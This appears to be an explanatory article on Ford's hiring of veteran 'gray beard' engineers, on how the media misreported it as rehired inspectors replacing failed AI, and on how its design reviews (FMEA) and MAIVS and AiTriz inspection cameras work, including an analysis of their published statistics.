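# Veteran engineers and AI quality inspection at Ford

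## What Ford announced and who the veterans are

Ford Motor Company hired or promoted between 300 and 350 experienced engineers and technical specialists in the three years to mid-2026, hoping to build vehicles with fewer faults. The programme became international news in the last week of June 2026, mostly as a story about artificial intelligence. In the popular version, Ford had handed quality control to AI, which failed, and then rehired more than 300 veteran quality inspectors to work alongside the AI and help train it.

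Ford says most of the veterans are engineers who review designs. Its press release of 25 June (Ford, 2026) described people with decades of design experience who meet weekly to look for weak points in a part before any factory builds it. Colleagues call them "gray beards". Other workers check the actual vehicles on the assembly line. They are plant inspectors, whose whole job is checking, and operators, who fit the parts and correct faults at their own stations. Both groups work alongside cameras running AI software.

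The mix-up matters because hiring people to review designs is evidence about how Ford had been designing its parts, while putting hundreds of inspectors back on the line would have suggested that its inspection cameras had failed.

### Designing a fault out, or looking for it

A coolant hose on a vehicle sometimes works loose. An engineer who studies the drawing may see that a worker can push the hose on halfway without feeling a difference, and may change the clip so that it either locks or falls off. Engineers call this designing the fault out. If nobody changes the clip, somebody has to check the hose on every vehicle, and that check can pass a loose hose (a missed defect) or stop a sound one (a false alarm). Inspection also misses some faults that no camera can detect. For example, a perfectly fitted hose made of the wrong rubber passes every check in the plant and splits three years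 later.

Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, described a case involving both inspection and redesign in *I’m the VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering. For Me, Quality is Personal* (2026), an interview Ford published in August. Workers at Ford's Essex engine plant take finished engines apart every day, and Ford tests the oil from such engines for traces of metal, which can reveal a bearing that is wearing too fast in an engine that still runs well. Ford can catch the problem through inspection and hold back the shipment. Poon also mentioned redesigning the bearing, so that later engines should not have the problem.

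Faults that nobody catches cost the carmaker money in warranty repairs and recalls. Under a warranty, the maker pays for individual owners' repairs during a fixed period. A recall covers a whole group of vehicles. Once the maker or a regulator finds a safety defect or a breach of a safety standard, the maker must notify the owners and offer a free remedy, often years after the vehicles left the plant. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, put the charge for one such group of nearly 700,000 crossovers at an estimated $570 million, about $800 a vehicle.

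Recall counts depend on how hard the regulator pushes as well as on the quality of the cars. Michael Brooks, who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, made this point when Ford broke the recall record in 2025. LaReau (2025), in *Ford has spent 18 months trying to fix quality problem*, quoted him as saying that Ford would look like a "quality disaster" to an outsider who did not know about the pressure from the American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

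To train a program to check the hose, people collect many photographs of the connection and label each one, for example as "good" or "defective". A computer then repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers until its results mostly match the labels. Its makers test it on labelled photographs that they did not use in training. The program learns what a good connection looks like from the labels, so careless labelling trains it badly. In its public statements of June and July 2026, Ford did not describe the veteran engineers labelling images.

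### From the press call to the headlines

Ford briefed reporters by telephone on 24 June 2026, a day before the research firm JD Power published a survey of new-car owners that placed Ford first among mainstream brands. The speakers included Poon and Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer. Much of the later coverage repeated their remarks from Bloomberg's report, which the trade site SupplyChainBrain republished as *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. Galhotra said Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" and that "we brought back technical specialists". Poon said Ford had mistakenly expected AI to produce a good vehicle if it was given the company's design requirements.

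In its press release the next day, Ford credited a 2023 reorganisation that put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under Galhotra. It also credited the replacement of about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial system, closer work with suppliers and heavier software testing. The release has three sentences on the veteran engineers and does not mention artificial intelligence. Someone who read only the release would have learned about a hiring programme inside a larger shake-up, not the AI failure described in coverage of the call.

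The word "inspectors" appeared in headlines almost at once. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded the headlines of 25 June in an AI incident database entry, *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures*. Bloomberg used "Rehiring Quality Inspectors" in one headline and "'Gray Beard' Inspectors" in another, on its legal news site. Yet the text that SupplyChainBrain republished refers to engineers throughout. The mistake is easy to make because Galhotra had talked about people who "hunt for failure points", which sounds like inspection, but he was describing work done before a part gets to the plant.

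Other outlets worked from these first reports. On 26 June, Stan (2026), in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*, relayed The Verge's account of the call. Rogelberg's article followed on 29 June, as did two others that recast the whole group as returning employees: Revell (2026), in *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*, for Fox Business, and Moore (2026), in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality*, for a manufacturing magazine. By 1 July a local television station, Fox 2 Detroit, was reporting "AI-related layoffs" in *Ford AI challenges*, although the article gives no evidence of any.

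Ford pushed back mildly in a statement to the car site Motor1, which revised its story on 2 July. The revised version, Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, includes Ford's wording about promotions and new talent near the top, but the summary above it still says that Ford "rehired 350 engineers". Four days later, the introduction to Bradley's (2026) *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* still said that Ford had fired many of its engineers in favour of AI.

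### How many, and how many had been there before

The accounts disagree on the number and, more importantly, on the verb.

| Date in 2026 | Account | Number | How they joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Press release, Ford | roughly 300 | hired |
| Late June | Bloomberg's report, in SupplyChainBrain | 350 over three years | hired; "many" former employees, others from suppliers |
| 26 June | Stan | 350 | rehired, newly hired or promoted |
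| 29 June | Revell | about 300 | rehired |
| 29 June | Moore | some 300 over three years | rehired |
| 29 June, updated later | Ford spokesperson, in Rogelberg | more than 350 | hired |
| 2 July | Ford's statement, in Rosenholtz | more than 350 | internal promotions or new talent |

Ford has not explained the gap between 300 and 350, which may be the result of loose rounding. It is just as likely that the smaller figure covers only engineers recruited for the vehicle engineering department, while the larger one also includes promoted staff and other specialists. That explanation would fit the wording of the release and the July statement, but not what Ford's spokesperson told Rogelberg, which was that the company "hired" all 350.

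Those last two statements are nearly identical. In Rogelberg's article, the spokesperson says AI is only as good as the people using it, which is "why we have hired" the specialists. In the Motor1 version, "why" becomes "one reason why", and "hired" becomes "added through internal promotions or new talent". Ford thus weakened the link to AI and broadened its description of who the people were. Neither version contains the word "rehired".

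No source gives the number who had worked at Ford before. Bloomberg says "many of them", Rosenholtz says "some", and Rogelberg mentions former employees and supplier staff without saying how many there were of each. A September article in The Autopian, *Why Ford Needed ‘Graybeards’ To Fix Problems AI Couldn’t Even See*, suggests the group was even more mixed. Drawing on a feature in the trade paper Automotive News, it describes Ford promoting its own engineers and other specialists and looking for others at suppliers and rival carmakers. The engineers Ford promoted had never left, and those who came from suppliers may never have worked there. Galhotra himself said "brought back", so "rehired" is accurate for part of the group, but not for all 350.

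### Did Ford dismiss them to make way for AI?

Many readers came away believing that Ford had replaced engineers with AI. The claim appeared in Bradley's article and in Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, had made it easy to believe by predicting earlier that AI would replace "literally half" of all white-collar workers, as Rosenholtz recalled. But that forecast was about workers in general and is little evidence of why particular engineers left Ford.

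The executives said very little on that question. According to Stan, Poon explained that experienced people had left before they could pass their knowledge into the systems "meant to replace them". That phrase is the closest the coverage comes to supporting the claim that the systems replaced these workers, but it is Stan's paraphrase, not a quotation from Poon. Stan also found Poon vague about why the workers had left. Ford has not published a breakdown of how many retired, took buyouts, found better jobs or lost their jobs.

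Ford did cut salaried staff, including engineers. CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers, reported that Ford's salaried positions fell by roughly 5,300, or around 15%, from a peak in 2020 to about 30,700 last year, and attributed the fall to restructuring for electric vehicles. In August 2022 Ford told employees that it would cut 2,000 salaried and 1,000 contract workers to lower costs and move from combustion engines to electric vehicles, as Fortune (2022) reported. Several hundred more cuts, mostly in engineering, followed in June 2023, and Michigan Public's *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost* (2023) gives the same two reasons.

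Ford was already shrinking its workforce before 2020. Michigan Public (2019) reported a plan to cut 7,000 white-collar jobs worldwide, a tenth of Ford's salaried staff, by reducing bureaucracy and giving each manager more people to supervise. The Autopian blames this period for Ford's later troubles, particularly the $11 billion restructuring under Jim Hackett, then chief executive. This is a journalist's inference, based partly on the age of the vehicles Ford has recalled, but it offers an explanation for a loss of expertise that doesn't involve AI.

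A company's stated reasons for job cuts may not be its real ones, but the timing and targets of Ford's cuts also show that its inspection cameras did not take the engineers' jobs. According to MENA TECH, a technology site, the first of Ford's two inspection systems, MAIVS, which uses mounted smartphones, dates from January 2024, and the second, AiTriz, which analyses live video, from December 2024. Both arrived after the cuts of 2022 and 2023. A firm can cut staff before a new tool is ready, but these cameras do the kind of checking that people do in the plants, and the 2022 cuts did not affect Ford's 56,000 union factory workers.

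The dates are less conclusive for the AI that Poon had in mind. Poon spoke of feeding design requirements to AI, which sounds like software for engineers rather than assembly-line cameras, and Ford has not named those tools or said when it began using them. A weaker version of the popular claim could therefore still be true, in which managers cut engineers to save money and assumed that software would make up for the lost experience. Galhotra's admission about relying on automated systems would be consistent with that. But nobody has yet produced a document, a former employee's account or an executive's statement showing that Ford dismissed engineers because AI was to take over their work.

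### One event, two labels

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor shows how much the accounts came to differ. This database gathers news articles, and AI software summarizes each event and labels the articles. The label "AI incident" means that an article describes harm that an AI system caused or helped to cause. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* includes harm to property, communities or the environment. Articles that only add background or report a company's response get the label "complementary information". The OECD warns readers not to treat any of this as its official view.

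The monitor lists eleven articles on the Ford story. It labels seven as incidents and four as background, though all of them concern the same few remarks by the same executives. The two Bloomberg headlines about inspectors received different labels. The software classified the AI's shortcomings as having caused no harm in one case and economic losses in the other. Another article received the incident label partly because of fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, which is unrelated to reviewing designs or inspecting parts.

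The summary at the top of the entry takes the harsher reading, that Ford replaced experienced engineers with AI and that this caused quality problems, 94 recalls and safety incidents. The recall figure is weak support for this. MENA TECH gives the same count for 2025 up to the time of its article, but adds that most of those recalls covered vehicles from before 2023, which Ford built before it had either inspection system. Ford's undated design software could have contributed, but no source connects it to a particular recall.

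A month before the press call, the OECD monitor made a similar leap in *Detroit Automakers Cut 20,000 White-Collar Jobs Due to AI-Driven Automation* (2026), which ties salaried job losses at General Motors, Ford and Stellantis directly to AI. Covering the same losses that month, The Next Web (2026) said the decline began before the current wave of AI, which was now making it worse. Its examples of AI-related cuts came from General Motors.

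## How the veteran engineers review designs before production

The veteran engineers' weekly design reviews are mandatory. In its release, Ford calls the veterans "internal auditors" and says they work free from daily production schedules. This removes a reason to overlook problems, since finding one late could make an engineer miss a deadline. A Ford representative described the meetings to Rogelberg as "peer" design reviews, which suggests that engineers question each other's work instead of having managers sign it off.

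The veterans are specialists. Poon told Automotive News that Ford needed experts "in all of our key technology areas", and The Autopian quotes him as saying they "have the scars on their back". Ford has not said how many designs a review covers, who else attends, or whether a veteran can stop a design that the responsible team wants to release. The last of these probably matters most, because if a project manager can overrule the auditor, some of the faults the auditor finds will reach the factory.

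Some of the returning engineers also mentor younger colleagues who had been struggling to keep quality up, according to Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans* (2026). Ford's statements give no details of how the mentoring works, but a design review would be a natural place for it, since a junior engineer who hears why a clip failed on an earlier truck can look for the same weakness in the next one.

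Ford has said little about specific faults the veterans have caught. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026), which draws on the same Automotive News feature, describes one case. Samuel Matt, one of the specialists, was working with a team on a new option for the Explorer SUV when they discovered, before the launch, that part of the manual tailgate closure did not work. Because they found the fault in testing, the case is evidence that specialists catch faults before customers do, but not that the weekly reviews catch them on the drawing.

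Catching a defect late can still save a lot of money. In 2023, hundreds of defects in the redesigned Super Duty truck forced Ford to slow production and hold back finished vehicles to inspect them by hand. Carscoops puts the cost at $1 billion. Ford's executives call this approach "find and fix" and say they are moving away from it.

### How a review can find a fault on paper

The car industry's standard method for this work is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). An archived Ford careers page from 2018 lists a "Failure Mode Avoidance" group that coached engineers in methods for making designs more robust, so Ford had people doing this sort of analysis years before the current programme. Ford has not disclosed whether the weekly reviews use FMEA.

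An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose a team is reviewing the plug that connects a car's reversing camera to the wiring.

1. The team writes down what the plug has to do, which is to carry the camera's signal for the life of the car.
2. It lists the ways the plug could fail to do that. One is that the plug shakes loose after a few months.
3. It works out the effect. The driver selects reverse and the screen stays blank. American rules require new cars to show a rear view, so the car also breaches a safety standard.
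4. It looks for the cause. A worker can push this plug in far enough that it looks seated, but not far enough to lock.
5. It notes what already guards against the failure, including any features of the design and the tests planned before production.

The engineers then give three ratings from 1 to 10, for severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how likely the failure is) and detection (how likely the planned tests are to miss the problem). A high detection rating is therefore bad. Under the older version of the method, the engineers multiply the three ratings to get a "risk priority number". The team gives the plug 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence because similar plugs have occasionally come loose, and 6 for detection because the planned tests use only fully inserted plugs, which makes its risk priority number 216.

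The team then redesigns the plug, adding a small slide that a worker can close only when the plug has locked. It also adds a test in which technicians leave plugs half inserted on purpose. The occurrence rating drops to 2 and the detection rating to 3. The severity rating stays at 9 because a blank screen is as bad as before.

| | First design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 9 | 9 |
| Occurrence | 4 | 2 |
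| Detection | 6 | 3 |
| Product | 216 | 54 |
| Action priority, 2019 handbook | High | Low |

The ratings in the table are ranks, not measurements, so they don't show that the risk has fallen by three quarters. On one widely used scale, an occurrence rating of 4 means about one failure in 10,000, and a rating of 2 means about one in a million. Halving the rating can therefore mean a hundredfold drop in failures.

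The product can also make very different faults look alike. A rattling piece of trim might get 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 9 for detection, which also makes 216, so ranking faults by the product would tie an annoying noise with an unlawful blank screen. Many companies made this worse by acting only on faults above a cut-off, often 100. A fault rated 9, 5 and 2 comes to 90 and falls below that cut-off, although it is serious and fairly likely. A team in a hurry could also get a fault below the cut-off by lowering one rating by a point.

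The main American and German car industry associations dropped the product of the three ratings in the joint handbook they published in 2019. Engineers still give the ratings, but they look up the combination in a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority for action. The table puts most weight on severity, then on occurrence, then on detection. If the priority is high, the team has to improve the design or its tests, or write down why the existing ones are good enough. The first plug and the rattling trim are no longer tied, because the plug gets a high priority and the trim a medium one. The fault that scored 90 also gets a high priority.

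Neither system covers a failure that nobody has listed. The team will list the half-inserted plug only if someone in the room has seen it happen or can imagine it. Thinking of possible failures is harder than the arithmetic, and it is where an engineer who has seen decades of failed parts should be most useful.

### "Ingesting" or "adjusting"

Outlets quote Poon's admission on the June press call differently. In the version SupplyChainBrain republished, Poon said Ford had "mistakenly" thought that "just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements that we had" would produce a high-quality product. Design requirements are written statements of what a part must do, such as survive certain temperatures.

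The Verge and outlets that follow it, including TechSpot and Carscoops, have "adjusting" where Bloomberg has "ingesting". More outlets seem to have printed "ingesting", but this is weak evidence because many of them copied Bloomberg. In effect, there are two reporters' versions of one telephone call, and only a recording would show which is right.

The choice of verb changes what Poon admitted. "Ingesting" would mean that Ford fed its existing requirements into AI software and wrongly assumed they contained enough for the software to produce or check designs well. "Adjusting" would mean that Ford changed the requirements when it brought in AI. It might have rewritten them in a form that software could handle, or relaxed a safety margin because a prediction looked reassuring. Relaxing a margin would be the more serious admission, because Ford would have lowered its own standards in reliance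 on the software.

Ford did make at least one requirement stricter. In an August interview, *I'm Ford's VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering* (Ghacham, 2026), Poon said Ford had raised its durability target for engines and transmissions from 10 years or 150,000 miles to 15 years or 225,000 miles. He presented this as an improvement, and it seems unlikely to be the mistake he meant in June.

"Ingesting" is probably the right word. It makes the remark about what Ford had fed into the software, which fits Poon's other comment on the call that AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it". The phrase "that we had" also sounds like a reference to existing documents. Assembly Magazine understood it this way, reporting that Ford had expected AI to get high-quality results from existing design requirements.

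### What the requirements leave out

A requirement for the camera plug might specify how hard a pull it must withstand once it has locked. The half-inserted plug never locked, so the design can meet this requirement and still fail on the road. Whoever wrote the requirement assumed that somebody would connect the plug properly. An engineer who has watched gloved workers fit plugs by feel behind a bumper is less likely to assume that.

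Requirements can also fail to reflect how customers use a vehicle. A target in miles is a poor measure of use for a work truck that idles for hours, because idling runs the engine without adding miles. Poon told Ghacham that Ford now uses data from customers' connected vehicles to make sure its testing covers unusual cases such as long idling.

Veteran engineers also know why a part looks the way it does. Suppose an engineer adds a rib to stop a bracket from cracking, but files the new drawing without recording the reason. Ten years later, a colleague looking for savings removes the rib because no requirement calls for it. The engineer who added it would have objected, but has retired. TechSpot gives a similar explanation of Ford's trouble, saying that much of what the departing engineers knew came from repeated product cycles, often existed only in their heads, and never reached the data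 used to train the AI.

According to an editor's note in The Autopian, Chrysler had this problem too. Many of its experienced people left with payouts during its financial crises, when the company had written down too little of what they knew. The editor also blames a habit of moving engineers to a new department every two years. This is one editor's account, but if engineers change jobs before they have seen their own designs fail, a company can run short of experts even when nobody leaves, and Ford's hiring would not fix that by itself.

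Ford could have given the software some more information, such as old FMEA sheets, warranty claims and recall reports, which describe many past failures, though Poon's remark mentions only requirements. A general-purpose AI model could also suggest that a plug might not lock, since engineers have written about such faults for years. But it would have no information about one supplier's plug repeatedly coming loose on one Ford truck unless somebody gave it the records, and some faults may have no records. Poon concluded that the most experienced people had to train the tools, which is a separate job from reviewing designs.

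### Which AI tools Poon might have meant

Ford uses AI at several stages between the first sketch and the finished vehicle, and Poon did not say which tools had disappointed the company. TechSpot took him to mean AI in both design and manufacturing. The BBC, in a report republished by the Safety Critical Systems Club, described the cameras in Ford's plants and soon afterward introduced the same quotation by saying that Ford's "AI-driven checks" had fallen short.

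The BBC's reading fits Poon's words poorly, though it is possible, especially as Galhotra had talked about relying on automated quality systems. An inspection camera usually learns from labelled pictures of parts, so a document about temperatures and pulling forces would do little to help it recognise a loose hose. Design requirements are mainly for engineers working at an earlier stage.

Ford has AI tools at the design stage. Foote (2025), in *Ford Using Deepseek AI, NVIDIA GPUs To Speed Up Development*, relayed a Wall Street Journal interview in which Bryan Goodman, Ford's director of artificial intelligence, said Ford was turning designers' sketches into three-dimensional models and had trained AI to predict the results of physical tests, including the stresses in a part. The trained model predicts a vehicle's air resistance in 10 seconds, which used to take 15 hours a run to calculate.

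Engineers typically train a model like this on many earlier simulations, and it then estimates the result for a new shape without running the full calculation. This lets them try thousands of shapes in the time they once spent on one. But the estimates tend to be less reliable for shapes unlike those in the training data, and an experienced engineer may notice when a new part has such a shape. The model also predicts only what engineers built it to predict, so even a perfect forecast of the stress in the camera plug would not show that a worker can leave it half inserted.

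Goodman also said Ford would use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Language models can read requirements, so they would fit the word "ingesting" better than a program that predicts air resistance. But Foote does not report Ford using them to write or check designs. The interview took place in March 2025, about two years after Ford began recruiting veterans, so if Poon was explaining why the recruiting began, he must have had older tools in mind.

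Ford also uses automation to test its vehicles' software. Carscoops reported in June that Ford has more than 100,000 AI-powered tests that put this software through unusual conditions, and a 40-person quality team whose task is to prevent software faults. When programmers change something late in development, they can rerun all the tests to check whether the change has broken anything else. In its release, Ford gives a larger figure, "hundreds of thousands of automated scenarios", and does not call them AI. The two descriptions may cover different sets of tests, or the reporters may have used "AI" for what Ford calls automation. A program can run a fixed list of tests without AI, and Ford has not explained what the AI adds. Poon praised these tests on the same call, so they are unlikely to be the mistake.

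Poon was also enthusiastic about a tool that examines test results from engines and transmissions. Each physical test produces complicated traces, or records of how a measurement changes over time, and Ford collects hundreds of traces a day. He told Ghacham, who manages Ford's communications on quality, that people struggle to spot a trace that differs slightly from the rest, while AI does this well because it can learn what normal looks like from thousands of earlier cases. Nobody has to describe the fault in advance. The tool needs a working engine to test, so it comes too late to replace a review of the drawings. Engineers also still have to find out why a trace looks odd.

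So Poon was probably referring to some kind of design software, though this is an inference from his job and his choice of words. Stan wrote that Ford's automated tools had amplified weak inputs instead of catching design flaws, but gave no example of a flaw they missed. Ford has not said which vehicles its engineers designed with the disappointing tools, what decisions they based on the results, or whether anyone checked those results before production. It also hasn't identified any faulty part that the tools let through. Even one example would help show whether the software misread the requirements or followed them correctly and still passed a bad part.

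## How cameras, operators and inspectors divide the checks in Ford's plants

Ford has disclosed much more about the cameras in its plants than about its design software. The cameras check whether workers have fitted particular parts correctly, which leaves plant inspectors to test things that are hard to photograph, such as whether a tailgate closes smoothly.

### One plug at a MAIVS station

MAIVS is the larger of Ford's two camera systems. Jason Barger, who manages the company's vision systems for manufacturing, explained it at an industry conference in Michigan (WardsAuto, 2026). It can find faults such as an electrical plug that a worker has not pushed fully in. The check for this fault has five steps.

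1. The station identifies the vehicle from its VIN, the serial number that every vehicle carries, and so which parts it should have.
2. A mounted iPhone photographs the plug as the vehicle moves past.
3. A model built with Maximo Visual Inspection, IBM's software for finding faults in pictures, classifies the plug as a pass or a fail.
4. If the plug fails, the operator gets an alert and the fault goes into Ford's quality records.
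5. The operator pushes the plug home. A process coach, which is Ford's name for a front-line supervisor, then closes the record and clears the vehicle.

The first step is there because a well-fitted part can still be the wrong one. The Lincoln Nautilus SUV has more than 300 configurations, according to a February article by Ford (2026) about its plant in Hangzhou, China. A model that checked only whether a bracket was well fitted would pass one meant for a different version of the car.

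The phone can take its picture automatically, but when a part is awkward to reach, a worker can take the photograph by hand or a robot can carry the camera inside the vehicle. Walter LaPlante, the Ford engineer who led the creation of MAIVS, described the robot in Popular Science's *The father-son duo changing the world of automotive engineering at Ford*. His team first tried the system in Chicago.

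Ford uses image-recognition software from IBM. IBM's *Asset inspection with Maximo Application Suite* describes a product that lets technicians collect and label pictures, train a model and load it onto a phone without writing code. Ford connected this software to the systems that run its plants. MAIVS won an internal Ford technology award, and LaPlante's colleague Taylor Shelby told Popular Science that the award was really for working out "how to get those things talking to each other".

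Accounts differ on whether the phone does the classifying. According to WardsAuto and Ford's Hangzhou article, the model runs on the phone. But an engineer at Ford's Kentucky Truck Plant told visitors that the phone sends its picture to a computer, according to Pickup Truck Talk's *Plant tour reveals Ford quality improving, work to be done* (2025). Ford may use both arrangements. Running the model on the phone saves money because the station doesn't need a server. In Hangzhou, a MAIVS unit costs roughly 30,000 yuan, compared with 150,000 for a conventional industrial camera system, and engineers can install the unit in two weeks instead of four months. Each check there takes less than two seconds.

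Ford also seems to handle faulty parts in different ways. The Bulletin's *How Ford is using AI, augmented-reality and 3D printing to improve quality* (2024) describes a kit of parts that stays at the station until someone corrects it. In Hangzhou, a failed check stops the line automatically. The statement Ford gave Rogelberg mentions only an alert, which lets the operator make the correction before the part moves on. Relying on an alert is less safe because a busy operator can overlook it or put it off, but can't forget about a kit that is blocking the station.

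Barger said that pushing in the loose plug takes one second at the station, but may take several hours of heavy repair once the vehicle reaches the end of the line. By then other workers may have covered the plug with carpet and seats, which somebody has to remove.

### Still pictures and live video

AiTriz, the second system, analyses continuous video instead of single photographs. MVPro Media's *From Recall Crisis to Vision-Driven Precision* links it to the F-150 pickup, which Ford builds in Dearborn. IMV Europe's *Ford deploys vision tech to detect defects in F-150 production* describes the technology on that truck as Ford's own.

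AiTriz cameras film a point on the line while people work there. A neural network, a program that has learned visual patterns from many examples, checks the footage for misaligned brackets, misplaced connectors and parts that are not fully seated. MVPro Media reports that the system can detect a part less than a millimetre out of place, and that it works despite changing light, shiny surfaces and workers walking through the frame.

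A still photograph suits yes-or-no checks at the end of a job, such as whether a plug is fully inserted or a car has the right door handle. IBM gives both as typical uses of its software, along with spotting parts that arrive damaged. It adds that people find half-inserted plugs hard to see when other components cover them. Pickup Truck Talk also mentions paint defects.

Video is more useful when a single photograph might miss the part. A worker's arm may hide a bracket when the phone takes its picture, but several seconds of video will probably include a clear view. Video could in principle also show that a worker had skipped a step that leaves no visible trace, such as the final tightening of a bolt, but no report describes Ford using AiTriz for this. The division between the two systems is not strict, since both check connectors.

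Neither system can see inside a part. In a letter included in its 2023 contract with the United Auto Workers (UAW), the main union in American car plants, Ford acknowledged that castings can arrive with porosity, or tiny holes in the metal, that shows only after machining (UAW, 2023). A camera or a person checking the casting on arrival would miss the holes.

### When MAIVS began and how far it has spread

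Ford was using MAIVS well before early 2024, the date that MVPro Media and MENA TECH both give for it. In *Mobile Artificial Intelligence Vision System*, a presentation at an automation trade show, LaPlante (2022) described an Apple device that ran IBM's software and alerted operators to defects. Sankaran (2022) wrote for IBM that Ford had given the software an award in December 2021. The two companies had been partners since 2020.

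According to the Bulletin, MAIVS made more than 60 million inspections in 2023, so Ford almost certainly launched it before January 2024. The wrong date may have come from Ford's Van Dyke plant in Michigan, which installed MAIVS that month to check its oil pumps.

Ford already had MAIVS, at least on a small scale, when it cut salaried staff in 2022 and 2023. The timing does not rule out a link between the two, although the cameras do a different job from the engineers who left. Because of the earlier start, some of the vehicles Ford built before 2023 and later recalled may also have gone past a MAIVS phone.

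Ford has since expanded the system quickly. In 2025, WardsAuto reported on a tour of Kentucky Truck Plant and said MAIVS was in 27 plants worldwide. That October, Galhotra told investors about a rollout of 900 AI cameras, according to Politis' *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Checks Fall Short*.

| Date | Account | Plants | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Popular Science | 20 worldwide | close to 300 phones |
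| September 2024 | The Bulletin | about 20 worldwide | more than 300 stations |
| 2025 | WardsAuto, Kentucky tour | 27 worldwide | not given |
| 2025 | MVPro Media | North America, number not given | nearly 700 MAIVS points; more than 30 for AiTriz |
| October 2025 | Galhotra, in Politis | not given | 900 AI cameras |
| About June 2026 | WardsAuto, conference report | 17 in North America | more than 1,000 workstations |
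| June 2026 | Ford's statement, in Rogelberg | 33 worldwide | more than 1,000 cameras |

The number of stations seems to have at least tripled in two years. The table doesn't show an exact growth rate, because its figures are variously for phones, stations and cameras, and one station may have several phones. The last two rows are hard to reconcile. If North America alone has more than 1,000 workstations, the worldwide total should be well above 1,000. Ford may have rounded down, or one account may have given a worldwide figure as a North American one.

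The inspection totals are even less consistent. WardsAuto reported in 2026 that MAIVS had made 150 million inspections. At the 2023 rate of 60 million a year, it would have passed that total by mid-2025 even with no new stations, and with three times as many stations it should have done so much sooner. The 150 million may cover only some plants or a shorter period, or the 60 million may have been a running total that a reporter mistook for an annual figure.

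### One flag in 375 inspections

In those 150 million inspections, MAIVS flagged 400,000 quality issues that a human worker might have missed, according to Ford, or one for every 375 inspections. This ratio is a rough measure of how often the system interrupts someone, not of how accurate it is.

One flag in 375 inspections is consistent with very different error rates. If all 400,000 flagged parts were faulty and the cameras passed another 400,000 faulty parts, there would be no false alarms, but the system would have missed half of the faults. If only 100,000 of the flagged parts were faulty and the cameras passed 1,000 other faulty parts, the system would have missed only about 1% of the faults, but three out of four alerts would have sent an operator to look at a sound part.

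Ford would have to record what operators saw when they checked each flagged part to find the false alarms, and somebody would have to re-examine a sample of the parts that passed to find the missed defects. Ford may do both, since a process coach closes every record, but it has not published the results. It also has not explained how it knows that workers might have missed the 400,000 issues. Showing this would take a trial in which people checked the same parts without the camera.

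False alarms can be common before engineers adjust a camera. At Ford's Chinese plants, a different system inspects copper pins on a motor line, and reflections from the shiny pins kept the camera from seeing them properly. After engineers added red lighting, the share of motors that passed the first time rose from 50% to 98%. The lighting didn't alter the pins, so if nothing else changed, nearly all the parts that had been failing were probably good.

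### Oil pumps at Van Dyke

Ford's best-documented success with MAIVS is at its Van Dyke plant, which makes transmissions and electric motors. The plant had roughly ten MAIVS stations in 2024. One checks a round rubber seal, called a squish tube, in the electric oil pump that cools a hybrid vehicle's motor.

In 2023, an average of 35 pumps a month with defective squish tubes were going into transmissions. The Bulletin gives these counts of rejected pumps around the time the plant installed the camera:

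| Month | Rejected pumps |
|---|---|
| June 2023, the highest ever | 63 |
| December 2023 | 26 |
| January 2024, camera installed | 17 |
| February 2024 | 13 |
| March 2024 | 0 |

The count then stayed at zero through the spring and summer. Rejections had already dropped by more than half between June and December, before the camera arrived, so comparing its results with the June peak would exaggerate its effect. But a plant that had been averaging 35 bad pumps a month would be very unlikely to have several months in a row with none by luck. The camera is the obvious explanation, unless Van Dyke also changed the seal or its supplier at about the same time.

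Despite the zero, operators may have gone on misplacing some seals and correcting them after an alert. Hayley Garnham, the plant's quality manager, said the tools stop a problem at the station so that workers can't pass the part forward. Operators may also have become more careful, because they now found out about a mistake within seconds. The number of alerts at that station would show which happened, if Ford published it.

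This case is better evidence than the 400,000 flags, because the plant seems to have counted bad pumps after they had left the station. If the camera had missed many faulty seals, some would have shown up in that later count. Still, the result covers only one seal in one plant, and Ford had good reason to choose a favorable example.

### Chassis parts in Hangzhou

The Hangzhou phones have checked 840,000 components and caught nearly 100 possible defects, or about one in 8,400, far below the one in 375 for MAIVS as a whole. Ford counts components in Hangzhou, and the station there photographs hundreds of them on the chassis, so the lower rate doesn't show that its workers are more careful. If the station checks 200 components on each vehicle, the 840,000 came from 4,200 vehicles, and the phones found a possible defect on about one vehicle in 42.

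Ford also reports 99.9% accuracy for checks of this kind. Applied to 840,000 components, that rate would mean 840 wrong results, more than eight for every defect caught. If the 100 defects caught were the only ones, a program that passed every part would be right 99.99% of the time. Ford does not explain the 99.9% figure in its article, but it probably measured it on test pictures in which faulty parts were much more common than on the line.

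The plant saves more than 3 million yuan a year by checking parts during assembly. If the phones took about a year to find the 100 defects, each catch would have saved 30,000 yuan, or roughly $4,000. That seems a lot for refitting a chassis part, so the saving probably also includes something else, such as the time of people who used to do the checks. Ford gives no breakdown, though one would help to show whether the cameras are replacing any inspectors.

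### What people check at Kentucky Truck Plant

Ford added people and cameras when it launched the redesigned Expedition SUV at Kentucky Truck Plant in Louisville. *Built for America* (Weborg, 2025), a Ford article published on 30 April, lists 1,200 additional inspections, more than 200 new inspectors, 72 new technology tests and six times as many AI inspection tools as at the previous Expedition launch. Ford does not give the number of tools, so the increase could be from 5 to 30 or from 50 to 300.

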